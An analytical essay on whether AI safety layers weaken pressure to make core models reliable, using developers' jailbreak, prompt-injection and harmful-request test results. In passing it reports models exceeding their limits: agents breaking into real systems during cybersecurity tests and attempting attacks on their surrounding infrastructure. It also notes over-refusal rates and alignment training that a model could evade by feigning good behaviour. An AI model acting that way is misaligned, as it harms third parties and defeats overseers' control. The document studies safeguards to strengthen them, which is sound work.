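If safety layers relax the pressure on the core model, developers' test results should show signs of it. After a developer adds a layer, the core model's failure rate with the layers off should rise in the area that the layer protects, or fall more slowly there than in other areas. The comparison is necessary because models tend to improve at most things from one release to the next. For example, a biology classifier doesn't block bad advice on eating disorders, so the core model's progress in that area gives a rough idea of how it would have progressed on biology without the classifier.

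The comparison comes down to one ratio:

relaxation ratio = (*p* after ÷ *p* before, protected area) ÷ (*p* after ÷ *p* before, unprotected areas)

Suppose failures fall by half in the area a safety layer protects and by nine-tenths elsewhere. The ratio of the shares that remain is 0.5 ÷ 0.1 = 5. Relaxation predicts a ratio above 1, so this result fits the prediction even though the core model has improved everywhere. A ratio near 1 would not be evidence of relaxation, and a ratio below 1 would be evidence against it. Calculating the ratio requires results for both areas from before and after the layer was added, all from the same tests with the safety layers turned off. Developers rarely publish all four results.

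### Work that has moved from the model to a layer

Meta's Llama models are an early example. On XSTest, a test of excessive refusals by Röttger and colleagues, Llama 2, released in 2023, refused 38% of harmless questions that merely sounded dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process. That December, Meta published Llama Guard, a separate model that labels prompts and answers as safe or unsafe. With Llama 3 in 2024, Meta reported far fewer mistaken refusals and advised developers to put safeguards such as Llama Guard around the model. In Meta's tests, Llama Guard 3 cut harmful answers by 65% on average but also blocked more harmless requests.

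Some of the safety work had clearly moved to a separate layer, but fewer mistaken refusals don't by themselves mean that the core model was less reliable. Llama 3 may have been better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Meta credited the drop in mistaken refusals to better post-training, which suggests that it was, but confirming this would require both models' results on the same harmful requests.

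Anthropic added classifiers because training alone did not stop jailbreaks. Its Constitutional Classifiers are filters trained on examples generated from written rules about permitted content. In Anthropic's first published tests, in 2025, jailbreak prompts succeeded 86% of the time without the classifiers and 4.4% of the time with them. The classifiers therefore missed about 5% of the jailbreaks that would otherwise have succeeded.

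*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a paper by Anthropic researchers, reports that the first version of Anthropic's classifiers needed 23% more computing power and refused 0.38% of production traffic, which limited where the company could use it. In the newer version, a small probe reads the model's internal activity in every exchange and sends suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier. Anthropic says this adds about 1% to the computing power needed, and the United Nations University puts the rate of mistaken refusals at 0.05%. A layer that needs so little computing power can run on all traffic, which leaves fewer places where a failure of the core model does harm. These figures are not evidence that Anthropic neglects the core model.

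Layers are also quicker to change than weights. After a jailbreak led to US export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic added a classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*).

Another quick fix is the system prompt, the standing instructions that a company adds to every conversation. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had become worse in some ways at responding to users who discussed suicide and self-harm, and that the model could do better on child safety. Anthropic largely dealt with both problems by changing the claude.ai system prompt, and said it was working on them in training for future models. A system prompt isn't strictly a safety layer, because it works by instructing the core model. But it is separate from the model's weights, and outside programmers who use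 the API have no such prompt unless they write one.

Three months later, Anthropic tested the next model, Mythos 5.1, without the system prompt. In long simulated conversations about self-harm, it behaved appropriately 60% of the time, compared with 54% for Mythos 5, but each figure has a margin of error of 14 percentage points. On child safety, the rate fell from 89% to 84%, a difference that chance could also explain. With the system prompt, Mythos 5.1 reached 94% on self-harm and 100% on child safety.

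Anthropic's reviewers saw some improvement in how the core model discussed self-harm. They also found that it sometimes treated self-harm as an effective way of coping, and Anthropic responded by changing the system prompt again. Three months is a short time to fix a problem through training, but this is still a well-documented case of a developer using outside instructions to get behaviour it wants the model to produce without them.

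Developers sometimes change only the safety layer. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic reduced Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% because they were stopping too much harmless work. The classifiers still blocked dual-use subjects such as virology and toxicology. To a biologist, Fable would have seemed much more willing to help, but this was not evidence that the core model's own refusals had changed.

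Vetted access gives developers another reason to leave refusals to the safety layers. Anthropic's Fable and Mythos share the same weights, so training them to refuse all advanced security work would also block the vetted researchers Mythos is meant for. A classifier can treat those researchers differently from other users. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a similar arrangement, in which a small group of testers got Astra's advanced cybersecurity abilities first and others could apply later through the Daybreak Blue programme. But a single set of weights can also apply different standards to different users, since OpenAI trained Astra to use a stricter refusal boundary for riskier accounts.

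### Harmful requests with the layers off

System cards are usually hard to compare because the tests change, but in September 2026 Anthropic reran several older models on its updated tests. The table shows how often each model gave a harmful answer to a harmful request and how often it refused a harmless one. The requests covered 16 policy areas in seven languages, and the classifiers were off.

| Model | Harmful answers, no system prompt | Harmful answers, claude.ai prompt | Mistaken refusals, no system prompt | Mistaken refusals, claude.ai prompt |
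|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 3.06% | 0.46% | 0.01% | 0.59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 3.33% | 0.80% | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| Opus 5 | 3.66% | 1.46% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Fable 5.1 | 5.33% | 0.47% | 0% | 0.34% |

The fairest comparison is between Fable 5 and its direct successor, Fable 5.1. Without the system prompt, Fable 5.1 gave harmful answers about 74% more often than Fable 5. Chance probably doesn't explain the increase, because Mythos 5, which has the same weights as Fable 5, scored 2.91%, only 0.15 percentage points from Fable 5's score. With the system prompt, the two Fable models performed almost identically. Someone who tested them only with the prompt would have missed the decline, as the fourth premise of the biological argument predicts.

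The extra failures were fairly mild. Anthropic compared Fable 5.1 with Opus 5 and traced most of the gap to questions about illegal drugs. The model tended to refuse the request but then add practical details meant to reduce harm, which Anthropic's deliberately strict grading counted as a failure. Anthropic had seen this in earlier models and notes that the system prompt largely corrects it. That may have made a fix in training seem less urgent, but Anthropic doesn't say so.

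The figures for mistaken refusals don't show whether Anthropic had made the model more willing to answer. Fable 5 already refused almost none of the harmless requests, so the rate could hardly have fallen further.

If Fable's classifiers had caused the decline, it should have been worst in cybersecurity and biology, the areas they cover. The next table compares Mythos 5 with Mythos 5.1, again without the classifiers.

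| Requests | Mainly covered by Fable's classifiers? | Failures, Mythos 5 | Failures, Mythos 5.1 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious coding | Yes | 9.3% | 9.7% | 1.04 |
| Malicious computer use | No | 14.3% | 14.3% | 1.00 |
| Harmful requests in 16 policy areas | No | 2.9% | 5.3% | 1.83 |

The relaxation ratio is 1.04 if computer use serves as the unprotected area and 0.57 if the general requests do. Neither ratio suggests that the classifiers weakened the core model. But the coding test has only 61 different requests, each repeated ten times, so it could miss quite a large change. Anthropic also found that Mythos 5.1 did worse than Mythos 5 in long conversations about biological weapons, which is a protected area, and in those about surveillance and violent extremism. Fable 5 already had these classifiers, so the comparison shows only what happened behind an existing layer. The effect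 of first adding that layer may have been different.

More heavily protected Claude models don't have consistently weaker refusals either. Fable 5.1's cybersecurity classifiers trigger more readily than Opus 5's. Without them, Fable 5.1's core model refused a larger share of the malicious coding requests than Opus 5 did (90.3% versus 83.6%), but a smaller share of the malicious computer tasks (85.7% versus 93.8%).

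### A stronger core model after stronger layers

OpenAI's recent models fit the theory even less well. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI strengthened the external system by adding classifiers that read the model's internal activity and by covering more of the jailbreaks its automated attackers had found. For Astra, it put more work into the model's own refusals. On OpenAI's set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, the refusal rate rose from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 91.5% for Astra. Failures fell almost fivefold, compared with about 35-fold on the biology jailbreaks discussed earlier.

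These large improvements occurred behind layers that had just become stronger, so a core model does not have to decay in a protected area. The model might still have improved more without that protection, but *Path to Astra* has no matching figures for harmful requests in an unprotected area, so the relaxation ratio remains unknown.

One cause of the improvement was a requirement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks. OpenAI judged that Astra had reached the framework's "Critical" level of cybersecurity ability, which requires stronger safeguards. In the budget model, a fixed requirement can override a developer's incentive to spend less on the core model, although OpenAI's requirement covers the whole set of safeguards, not the core model alone.

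The other cause was an accident during a cybersecurity test, in which OpenAI's agents compromised systems belonging to Hugging Face. OpenAI believes its production safeguards would have prevented this. It paused some frontier training for two weeks, secured its training systems and tightened its alignment training. It also built a test that tempts a model to attack the computer systems around it rather than do the job it has. With its production safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of runs, while Astra never did. In a later correction to the Astra system card, OpenAI cautioned that such an absence of failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

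Anthropic has reported similar accidents. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers a test in which the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately allowed internet access. In nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of the test and affected real people and organisations.

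In all of Anthropic's cases, the models ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that protect the public versions. The company then raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". Such accidents restore some of the pressure to make the underlying model reliable, because its failures have consequences when safeguards don't catch them. Similarly, an unreliable protective layer leaves an organism's defects exposed to selection in some generations. A developer that always tested its models with every safeguard on would be under less of this pressure.

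### Instructions hidden in web pages and files

Developers also add layers against prompt injection. Anthropic's probes scan the material an agent has just read before the agent acts on it. Auto mode adds to the probes a classifier that blocks dangerous actions. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded when the models could reason before answering. In the coding test, Gray Swan's automated attacker had trained on the same 40 scenarios and made 200 attempts at each, so Anthropic treats the results as a stress test, not a forecast.

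| Model | Coding, probes off | Coding, probes on | Browsing, probes off | Browsing, auto mode on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 86.87% | 34.09% | 6.04% | 0.09% |
| Sonnet 5 | 19.47% | 15.76% | 0.28% | 0% |
| Opus 5 | 90.93% | 18.21% | 2.09% | 0% |
| Fable 5.1 | 56.87% | 12.80% | 2.64% | 0% |

In coding, Fable 5.1 is the safest model with the probes on, but with them off, attacks succeed almost three times as often on it as on Sonnet 5. The probes reduce successful attacks on Fable 5.1 by more than three-quarters and those on Sonnet 5 by less than a fifth. A layer's miss rate can therefore vary widely between models, even those from the same company.

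With "probes off", Anthropic's other classifiers were still running and passed many requests to older models. In the coding test, they redirected about 64% of Fable 5.1's requests, and every successful attack came through the older model. No attack succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

The browsing results show the same problem on a smaller scale. Older models handled about 16% of the 1,100 attempted attacks on Fable 5.1 but accounted for 21 of the 29 that succeeded. Attacks succeeded about 12% of the time against the older models and 0.9% of the time against Fable 5.1 itself. A layer meant to stop people from misusing the model had made the product easier for other people to attack.

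The formula *p* × *m* assumes that layers only catch failures. When a layer replaces the core model's answer with another model's, the formula needs an extra term:

system failure rate = *p* × *m* + rate of failures that the layers introduce

The extra term can also matter outside prompt injection. In Anthropic's general audit of model behaviour, Fable 5.1 with its fallback models scored slightly worse than Mythos 5.1 alone, because the older models answered some requests that Mythos 5.1 would have refused.

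Gray Swan's separate benchmark of fixed attacks gives a clearer view of the core model, because Anthropic reports separately on the requests that each model answered itself. Attacks succeeded in 1.43% of those requests for Fable 5 and 0.07% for Fable 5.1, about a 20-fold improvement. The two samples differ somewhat, since the classifiers diverted 60% of Fable 5's requests but only 23% of Fable 5.1's. Even so, the core model probably became much better at resisting prompt injection, which Anthropic also guards against with probes. Over the same three months, its handling of harmful requests got worse.

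### Models that anyone can download

A company that publishes a model's weights can't force anyone to keep safety layers around it. If layers relax the pressure to make the core model reliable, we would expect a developer to make its downloadable models more reliable than the ones it runs behind classifiers. OpenAI has released both kinds. In August 2025, it published two downloadable models, gpt-oss, and compared them with o4-mini, which it offered only through its own services. The gpt-oss models were about as good as o4-mini at refusing disallowed requests and resisting jailbreaks, but were generally worse at putting the system's instructions ahead of conflicting ones from a user.

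This is not what relaxation predicts. But OpenAI may have used much the same safety training for all of these models, which also differ in other ways that affect reliability.

OpenAI took some precautions that suit a model it can't recall after release. It fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity, and concluded that even this version stayed below its threshold for high risk. It also filtered hazardous biology out of the training data. Two months earlier, BGR (2025) had reported that OpenAI preferred to control how the models behind ChatGPT learned advanced biology and chemistry rather than keep such material out altogether.

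That contrast looks like relaxation, since OpenAI seems to have removed dangerous knowledge from the model it couldn't surround with safety layers and kept it in the ones it could. However, it took the biology filter for gpt-oss from GPT-4o, which it ran behind its own safeguards, so having layers had not stopped it from filtering GPT-4o's data.

*Deep Ignorance*, a 2025 study by O'Brien and colleagues, tested such filtering on models with 6.9 billion weights, training some of them from scratch on data without texts related to biological threats. Filtering did not harm the models' other abilities, and the filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of the excluded kind of text. Safety methods applied after training failed more than ten times sooner. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt,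 so a search tool could restore some of what filtering had removed.

The study shows that developers can build protection into the core model that is hard to remove. It doesn't show that any developer neglected to do so because it had classifiers. It also suggests that refusal rates are a poor way to compare downloadable models with models that can't be downloaded. Anyone who has the weights can remove refusals by fine-tuning, so the developer gains little by perfecting them and more by leaving dangerous knowledge out of the model. A company that sells access to vetted biologists has an incentive to keep that knowledge in, because its customers want it.

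A company that releases its model's weights may also bear less of the harm the model causes, because victims find it harder to trace the harm to the company. This weakens the pressure to make the core model reliable, even when there are no safety layers.

### Low risk because of limited ability

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's argument that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as a best guess that the risk was low as of July 2026. They attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities and less to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher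 risk. They based their review solely on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions.

It is tempting to read this as evidence of relaxation, because METR did not find Anthropic's alignment training reassuring enough by itself. But the judgement reveals very little about the core failure rate. Let *a* be the chance that a failure which gets past the layers leads to a catastrophe. The risk per request is then

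*a* × *p* × *m*

If the models aren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, *a* is close to zero, and the risk is low whether the core model fails on 1 request in 100 or 1 in 10,000. METR's agreement that the risk is low is therefore no evidence that the core models are reliable. The relaxation hypothesis also concerns how *p* changes once a developer has layers, which a review of the models at one date can't measure.

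A model's limited ability makes its failures less harmful without making them less common, somewhat as a protective layer does. Unlike a classifier, this protection weakens as the developer succeeds in its main business of building more capable models. Anthropic shared much more private information for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which found that catastrophic risk from the July models was low in that area too. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

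### Why the record cannot decide the matter

The published results count against a strong version of the theory, in which core models reliably get worse wherever layers protect them. Astra's refusals and Fable 5.1's resistance to prompt injection both improved greatly in protected areas. The record doesn't show whether they would have improved even more without the layers.

The relaxation ratio removes the effect of general progress only if that progress is equal in every area, which is unlikely. A more capable model may get much better at recognising a disguised request for a cyberattack without getting better at talking to someone in distress. Developers also put layers in the areas that worry them most, and they tend to spend more on training in those areas too, as OpenAI did for Astra. That extra training could push the ratio below 1 even if each classifier somewhat reduced the pressure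 to make the core model reliable.

Competition could have the opposite effect. Customers dislike mistaken refusals, so a company might make its model more willing to answer whether or not it had classifiers. Meta had good reason to make Llama 3 less cautious than Llama 2 even without Llama Guard. If harmful answers also rose, the layer would appear responsible because of the timing, even though the real cause was pressure from customers.

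Companies also choose which results to publish. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 had become worse at handling harmful requests, so it does publish some unfavourable results. But outsiders can't tell how many other comparisons a company ran, or whether it dropped a test because models had become too good at it or for a less legitimate reason.

Independent testing could help with this, but Anthropic has made it harder to get results with the safety layers off. As its models have become more capable, it has tightened security for external tests and now requires them to run with its blocking classifiers on. Two firms, Trajectory Labs and 10a Labs, together sent Fable 5.1 more than 13,000 cybersecurity prompts under these conditions, and neither got a working exploit from that model alone. These results are good evidence about the protected product, but they can't show how often the core model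 would have refused without the classifiers.

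## When a less reliable core model matters and how its decay can be seen

The two firms that tested Fable 5.1 with its classifiers on learned how the product the public uses behaves. If the whole system meets its safety target, it isn't obvious why it matters how the core model would behave on its own.

### The case that the core model is secondary

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, argue that judging a model by itself is usually a mistake. For example, a phishing email might contain a warning about a close deadline and a link to click. The harm comes from the web page behind the link, which the model has no access to. The email can be ordinary, so a model could avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write emails. Similarly, a model that never writes anything false can still summarise real news stories accurately for a propagandist, who adds the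 misleading context afterwards.

For requests like these, *p* has no definite value, because whether an answer is a failure depends on who the user is. An outside layer can have information that the model lacks. Someone investigating an account can look at hundreds of its requests together, which Narayanan and Kapoor consider far easier than building safety into the model. They conclude that defences against misuse must lie mainly outside the model. If they are right, a developer that moves effort from the core model to account monitoring is putting its safety work where it can succeed.

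McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) point out in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* that traditional safety engineering assesses a system in its context of use. For a self-driving car, that context includes the road layout, speed limits and weather. There is also a financial argument, because in the budget model a manager who accepted a weaker core model behind good classifiers cut total costs by 85% and still got a safer system.

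That choice is sound if the layers are present wherever the model runs, the developer has measured *m* on the core model's actual failures, and somebody would notice if *p* or *m* changed.

Narayanan and Kapoor think their argument applies less strongly to accidents and prompt injection, and they make an exception for sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever anyone does with them. They also exclude cases where people rely on a model's wrong answers, and agree that studying the model makes sense there. Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replies that some safeguards belong in the model and others in the system around it, so a blanket rule is unhelpful. Both positions allow for failures that anyone with the facts can recognise from the exchange alone, such as an agent deleting the wrong database or a chatbot giving the wrong voting deadline. For these failures,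 *p* has a definite value and can get worse.

### Products without the layers

*New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports on a study done for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good before the US midterm elections of November 2026. Researchers put common questions from Google's search suggestions to seven AI services. In an October sample, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline. The share of these answers that were wrong or outdated was one in three for Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT.

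NPR covered the study on 2 November. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the story, *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), an Anthropic spokesperson said that some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active, because the researchers did part of their work through an API. The nonprofit told NPR that it had found Claude's answers through the API comparable to those on the website.

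If Anthropic's explanation accounts for the errors, the fourth premise applies. Voters on the website would be protected, while voters using another company's app built on the same model would get the core model's mistakes. If the nonprofit is right, the website's safeguards had a miss rate close to 1 for this kind of error, so they weren't hiding the core model's mistakes.

Both could be partly right. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes a banner on Claude.ai that sends people with voting questions to TurboVote, a nonpartisan information service. The banner doesn't correct Claude's answer, so a researcher who graded only the text would find the same mistakes on the website, although a voter there would also see a link to a better source. But the nonprofit's comparison was internal, so outsiders can't check how similar the answers were. The study also doesn't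 show decay, which would require results from earlier models on the same questions.

NPR also ran its own test. Claude first declined to recommend candidates but, after further prompting, gave lists to a liberal and a conservative voter. Anthropic said it had recently changed Claude's default instructions on Claude.ai to improve its answers to such requests, a change that doesn't apply to the API.

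An earlier dispute gives clearer evidence that a layer can hide a model's errors. In early 2024, journalists at Proof News and researchers at the Institute for Advanced Study tested five leading models through their APIs and found that they often answered voting questions wrongly. A Meta spokesperson told Fortune (2024) that the findings were "meaningless" because people normally use a chatbot, not the API. For *Leading AI Companies OpenAI and Anthropic Are Not Keeping Their Election Promises*, Proof News then put six of the questions to the consumer chatbots. Google had restricted the election questions that its Gemini chatbot would answer, so Gemini suggested a Google search every time. Those replies weren't very helpful, but they weren't wrong, as the API's answers had often been. Testing only the chatbot would not have shown how well the underlying model knew the voting rules.

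The retest also showed that a layer can be missing from the product it was meant for. Anthropic had promised to direct voters to TurboVote, but Claude never did so in the test. The company blamed bugs that had delayed the election prompt. Six questions are too few to estimate an error rate, but they were enough to show that the layer was missing.

Small gaps in coverage have a large effect on the system failure rate. If a share *g* of requests reaches the core model without any layers, the overall miss rate is

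(1 − *g*) × *m* + *g*

With *m* = 0.01 and *g* = 0.05, this comes to 0.0595. Failures reach the world about six times as often as one would expect from the classifiers' test results, and 84% of them come from the unprotected 5% of traffic. Perfect classifiers would prevent only the remaining 16%. A core model that failed a tenth as often would prevent 90%, because its reliability also applies where there are no classifiers.

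### Layers that fail with the core model

Even when every layer is running, the layers may fail on the same requests as the core model. When several protections fail for the same reason, engineers call it a common-cause failure, and the reason can be hard to foresee. *A Fresh Look at the Reliability of Long-term Digital Storage*, by Baker, Shah and colleagues, describes a data centre in New York that was destroyed in the attacks of 11 September 2001. Its work switched to a backup centre across the river, as planned. But chaos in the streets kept staff from getting there, and eventually the backup couldn't continue without them.

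Software engineers once hoped to avoid shared failures by having several teams write the same program separately and letting the versions vote on each result. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, report that some people concluded each version could be less reliable than a single program would have to be, because voting would make up the difference. One proposal was to buy programs by mail order from hobbyists. This reasoning explicitly supports relaxing the pressure to make a protected part reliable, and it depends on the versions failing independently.

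To test that assumption, Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each program had to pass 200 tests and was then run on a million more. Of the 27 programs, 23 gave the right result more than 99.9% of the time. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that if the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed on the same test about 127 times. This happened 1,255 times, and on two of the tests eight programs failed together.

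The students had not copied from each other. Four of them compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles, which is correct in exact arithmetic but not when a computer rounds the numbers. Knight and Leveson suggest some parts of a problem may be harder than others and lead different people to the same mistake.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents. They collected 48 programs that passed the entry test, written in three languages with models from several companies. On 429 tests, at least two programs failed together, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. Many programs made the same geometrical error about the smallest circle enclosing three points.

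Shared failures reduce the value of a backup but do not eliminate it. Voting still cut the average number of failed tests from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. It helped most against mistakes that only one program made. The worst single program failed on 10,469 tests, while the worst group of three failed on 419.

In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) measured the same effect in safety layers for AI agents. The test set included 560 actions that a safeguard should block, such as deleting a production database. One layer was a list of 174 rules that match patterns in the text of an action, and the others were language models acting as judges.

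| Pair of layers | Missed by each alone | Missed by both, if independent | Missed by both, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and an AI judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two AI judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

A layer's own score is a poor guide to what it adds to other layers. Each AI judge missed about a tenth of the dangerous actions, but one of them missed about half of those that had already got past the other. The rules performed worse alone but added much more to a judge than a second judge did, because they work in a different way. An extra pack of rules cut the rule layer's own misses by a fifth, yet caught nothing that any group of three AI judges had let through.

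These results come from fixed examples, with no attacker trying to get around the layers. Someone who knew the rules could write an action that matched none of them. Even without an attacker, the rules missed 52.9% of the dangerous actions in one unfamiliar set of examples.

A core model that refuses a request is in effect acting as a judge, so a classifier built from a similar language model is likely to behave more like a second judge than like the list of rules. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites evidence that the errors of different models become more correlated as the models become more capable. If so, the overlap could grow, and *m* could rise from one generation to the next while the classifier's score on its own test stayed the same. *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (2026) lists as an open question whether the layers around AI agents fail independently enough to provide real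 assurance.

Techniques for training the core model may also fail under the same conditions. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2026) compared seven alignment techniques against seven conditions that could make them fail. Three of the techniques are easy to add to current models and involve training on human ratings, another AI's ratings, or a weaker supervisor's labels. All three could fail under the same five conditions, including a model that learns early to feign good behaviour and training that carries over badly to new situations. Representation engineering, which detects and changes concepts in a model's internal activity, was vulnerable to only two of the seven. It is therefore more useful in combination with the other techniques than its own reliability would suggest.

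Dung and Mai reached these judgements by argument rather than experiment, and call the analysis exploratory. They also left out external monitoring, so their comparison doesn't measure the overlap between a core model and its safety layers. But developers train many classifiers in similar ways to the models those classifiers protect, so both may inherit the same weaknesses.

A hypothetical example shows how shared weaknesses distort the product *p* × *m*. A core model fails on 1,000 of every million requests. In 900 of these, the harm is obvious and the layers miss 1 in 100. The other 100 are disguised requests that the core model and the classifier fail to recognise for the same reason, and the layers miss half of them. The developer has tested the classifier only on obvious cases and so believes *m* is 0.01.

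| Core model | Obvious failures per million | Disguised failures per million | System failures the developer expects | Actual system failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 900 | 100 | 10 | 59 |
| Obvious failures double | 1,800 | 100 | 19 | 68 |
| Disguised failures double | 900 | 200 | 11 | 109 |

The original system is already about six times less safe than the developer thinks. The last row is more troubling, because the core failure rate rises by only 10% but the number of failures that reach the world almost doubles. In the row above it, the core failure rate rises by 90% and system failures by 15%, so the effect on safety depends on which core failures increase.

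The mistake also weakens the pressure to prevent disguised failures, where that pressure is most needed. In the budget model, the developer counts a disguised failure as 0.01*h* of harm when the true figure is 0.5*h*, so it undervalues preventing one by a factor of 50. Attackers make this worse by increasing the share of disguised requests, since, as OscarD points out, an intelligent adversary can probe every layer and aim for the places where the weaknesses line up.

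A developer can avoid the error by collecting the core model's actual failures with the layers off, sorting them by type and then testing the layers on them. If one type made up a tenth of the failures and the layers missed half of that type, a thousand failures would be enough to show it. At *p* = 1 in 1,000, finding a thousand failures in ordinary traffic would mean examining about a million requests, though deliberate attacks would produce them faster.

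### Why results for the whole system hide decay

With *m* = 0.01, a core failure rate that doubles from 0.001 to 0.002 raises the system failure rate from 0.00001 to 0.00002. To detect the change, the developer has to compare a group of requests from before with a group from after. If the failure rates in the two groups are *f*₁ and *f*₂, and both are small, the number of requests needed in each group is roughly

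7.85 × (*f*₁ + *f*₂) / (*f*₂ − *f*₁)²

The constant 7.85 gives the comparison an 80% chance of detecting a real change and a 5% chance of showing a change, in either direction, when there is none.

| Rise in the core failure rate | Failures expected in the first group | Requests per group, layers off | Requests per group, layers on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 23.5 | 23,500 | 2.35 million |
| 50% | 78 | 78,000 | 7.8 million |
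| 20% | 430 | 430,000 | 43 million |

The developer needs to find the same number of failures with or without the layers. But the layers remove 99 failures out of 100, so the developer has to examine 100 times as many requests to find that many.

A popular chatbot receives 2.35 million requests very quickly, but the failures among them are hard to recognise because no layer flagged them. If a person needed a minute to check each exchange, comparing two groups of that size would take about 78,000 hours, or more than 40 years of full-time work. With the layers off, the same comparison would take about 780 hours.

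An automatic grader is much faster, but its mistakes matter more when failures are rare. With the layers on, a grader that raises one false alarm in every 10,000 requests would report ten false failures for each real one. Detecting the doubling would then take about 18 million requests per group instead of 2.35 million. With the layers off, the same grader would need only about 25,000, because real failures would outnumber its false alarms by ten to one.

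The safety layer makes a defect's effect too small to distinguish from random variation, as happens at the drift barrier. But a developer can immediately make the effect 100 times larger by switching the layer off in a test.

Even with the layers off, a random sample can miss a decline in how reliably the model handles a rare kind of request. Anthropic told NPR that people asked whom or what to vote for in about 0.01% of US Claude conversations during one week in September 2026. A random sample of 23,500 conversations would contain about two or three of these. Developers therefore need separate tests for rare but important subjects, each with enough requests to detect a decline.

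At very low failure rates, testing the whole system becomes impractical. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that statistical testing can't feasibly establish the reliability that life-critical software needs, and that experiments in that range can't justify assuming that separately written programs fail independently. So people are most tempted to multiply two moderate failure rates where they can't check the result directly.

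### Ways to restore the pressure

Developers have at least four ways to make core failures matter again. Only one of them, a binding limit on the core model's failure rate, by itself creates pressure to make the model more reliable. The others supply information that managers can ignore.

**Routine tests with the layers off.** At the rates above, detecting a doubling takes about 23,500 graded answers for each subject and each model version. The developer also has to keep the test secure, because some of the answers will be dangerous. OpenAI already runs its standard safety evaluations with the layers off, and Anthropic publishes some results from tests without its classifiers.

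The test must remove the outside layers but keep the model's safety training. In Anthropic's April 2026 account of its election work, its latest models refused nearly every task in a simulated influence campaign with "safeguards and training in place". Without the safeguards, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 completed more than half of the tasks. Anthropic ran that second test to measure the models' raw abilities, so it doesn't measure *p*, which is how often the trained model would agree to run such a campaign.

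**A separate failure limit for the core model.** A fixed limit on the core model's failure rate, measured with the layers off, keeps the pressure on it from relaxing as classifiers improve, but it can be expensive. In the budget model with the steeper cost curve and a layer with *m* = 0.01, the core model with the lowest combined cost of reliability and harm fails once in 100 requests. Limiting it to one failure in 1,000 makes the system ten times safer but raises that combined cost about fivefold. If 5% of the traffic has no layers, the same limit only doubles the cost, because a reliable core model then prevents many more failures. A limit is therefore easiest to justify for a model that a company sells in many forms, some of them unprotected. It makes little sense for requests like the phishing email, where nobody can define a core failure without knowing the context.

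OpenAI's safety bar for the core model is the closest published example of a limit on the model itself. A company could meet a broader requirement, like the one in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, by improving its classifiers without changing the core model. A limit also has to hold under pressure to waive it. Under such pressure, NASA waived its redundancy requirement for the shuttle's booster joints.

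**Counting blocked failures as core defects.** Each time a layer stops a harmful answer, the developer can record a fault in the core model as well as a success for the layer. In the budget model, this raises *r*, the cost of a caught failure, for the team that trains the core model. It also lets the developer detect decay without disabling any layers. At *p* = 1 in 1,000, the layers catch 990 failures in every million requests, so a doubling of *p* shows up almost as quickly as it would with the layers off.

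Someone has to separate false alarms from the core model's real failures. If the layers wrongly block 0.05% of requests, the rate reported for Anthropic's newer classifiers, they produce 500 false alarms per million requests, which is about a third of all blocks. Detecting a doubling of the core model's failure rate would still take only about 32,000 requests per group, as long as the classifier stays the same. A developer that updates its classifier can keep running a frozen copy of the old one in the background to measure the core model.

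Counting blocked failures is much less useful for detecting the disguised cases that layers tend to miss. In the earlier example, doubling those cases raises correct blocks by only 5%, from 941 to 991 per million, while system failures rise by 85%. Counting blocks also gives the core team a reason to argue for a less sensitive classifier, since fewer blocks would make its model look better.

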